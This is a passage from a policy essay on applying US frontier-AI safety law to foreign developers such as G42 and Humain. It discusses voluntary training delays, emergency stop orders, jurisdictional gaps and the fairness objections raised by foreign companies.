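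Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

Both companies accepted a delay while competing hard with each other, which weakens the claim that safety duties would cripple American companies. Their decisions also show that a developer can act on a bad test result, which is what a testing condition requires of a foreign buyer.

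The two decisions fall short as substitutes for law. OpenAI wrote the standard that GPT-6.1 failed and can rewrite it before the next model. Amodei's successor could start a training run the day after taking over. Neither decision required anything of Google or G42, and a rival that does not pause reduces the benefit of waiting. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay.

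The Office of Rep. Whitesides cites a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing frontier AI development. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants the law to require independent monitors inside every AI company. In a letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

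A company's caution about its own models does not guarantee that it will support a strict law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. A foreign buyer could fairly ask why it should agree to a binding condition when the most safety-minded American developer preferred a weak law.

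### Hard cases

A clearly written American law could still bind OpenAI if it trained a model in a data centre that G42 runs in Abu Dhabi. Testing would be fairly simple, because the evaluators need the model and the people who built it, and can work with both from San Francisco. Stopping the run would be harder. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who knows of the order and helps the developer to continue. G42 would break American law by keeping the chips running for OpenAI, even if its contract or the Emirati government required it to. Congress could copy the exception from the employment law and excuse conduct that the host country's law compels, but then any host could override the safety rule by passing its own law. A narrower exception for record-keeping and data protection would respect local law without letting the host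 block an emergency stop. The two governments should agree on this before the data centre opens.

A state-owned developer such as Saudi Arabia's Humain is harder to regulate this way. American courts generally cannot hear cases against companies owned by a foreign state, except over certain commercial activities connected with the United States. Selling a model to American customers would qualify, while training one for Saudi ministries probably would not. The July bill's heaviest duties also apply only to companies that pass both a spending and a revenue threshold. If Humain spent $12 billion on AI in three years but earned only $1 billion, it would avoid those duties, while an American developer with the same spending and $6 billion in revenue would need a licensed verifier. The bill does count the revenue of affiliates, so if those included every company the Saudi state controls, the national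 oil company alone would put Humain over the revenue threshold. A threshold based on computing power or the model's capabilities would avoid treating the two developers differently because of their revenue.

The July bill treats governments unequally too. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" but not that of other governments. A Saudi developer that came under the bill would have to assess dangers arising from its own government's use of a model, while an American military supplier could leave out the Pentagon's lawful use. Premise 3 applies here after all, because the American state would be demanding something it does not accept for itself. The United States could instead exempt properly controlled military models on both sides, or send all of them to a classified review.

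A developer might also move to escape the rule. Moving the computers would achieve little, since a law can apply to a developer wherever it trains, and the July bill adds the operations used in later training to those of the original run. Moving the headquarters would not help either while the company still sold to Americans or Europeans. The bill's emergency orders also bind a developer's successors, so the company could not escape one by transferring the model to a new firm in Abu Dhabi.

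The real gap is a developer that gives up both markets or keeps its best model for its own research. The United States could not then regulate it through its nationality or its customers. It would still need chips, and the United States could bind it with a condition on their use until it found another supplier. A company that trained on Chinese chips in a friendly country would be beyond laws based on nationality, customers or chips. Few American developers would give up most of their customers to avoid a test, but one facing a strict limit on training might, which is another reason to begin with tests and reports.

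### Foreign developers have no vote

Foreigners can object that a law of this kind governs them without giving them a say in it. American developers who find a test pointless can campaign against the representatives who voted for it. Emirati citizens do not elect members of Congress, so G42 can only comply, hire a lobbyist or buy its chips elsewhere. The European Union regulates OpenAI on much the same basis as the United States would regulate G42, and the Trump administration takes the objection seriously when foreign governments regulate American companies. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that America would not accept foreign governments tightening the screws on its technology companies.

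The usual reply is that American developers bear every duty the law places on foreign ones. Justice Robert Jackson gave the best argument for such general rules in a 1949 case about advertising on New York delivery trucks. He wrote that the most effective guarantee against arbitrary government is to make officials impose on everyone what they would impose on a minority. OpenAI and Google will resist a needlessly expensive test, and if the rule is general, their resistance also protects G42. Foreign companies would have no such defenders in Washington against a chip condition that applied only to them.

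The protection extends only as far as the companies' interests coincide. An American developer has no particular reason to care whether a test works in Arabic. More seriously, reporting to the Commerce Department is a greater burden for G42 than for OpenAI, because G42 would be reporting to a foreign government. Washington could let an Emirati agency receive the report and certify the result, much as American derivatives regulators let some foreign banks follow comparable rules in their home countries.

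Foreign companies and governments can also have a say in the details without a vote. The July bill requires the regulator to propose its rules publicly and take comments before adopting them, and they can take part in that process. If they could also challenge orders against them in court on the same terms as an American developer, their remaining objection would mostly be to having a safety law at all. Most of the people whom an untested model might harm live outside both countries and have no vote on that question either.
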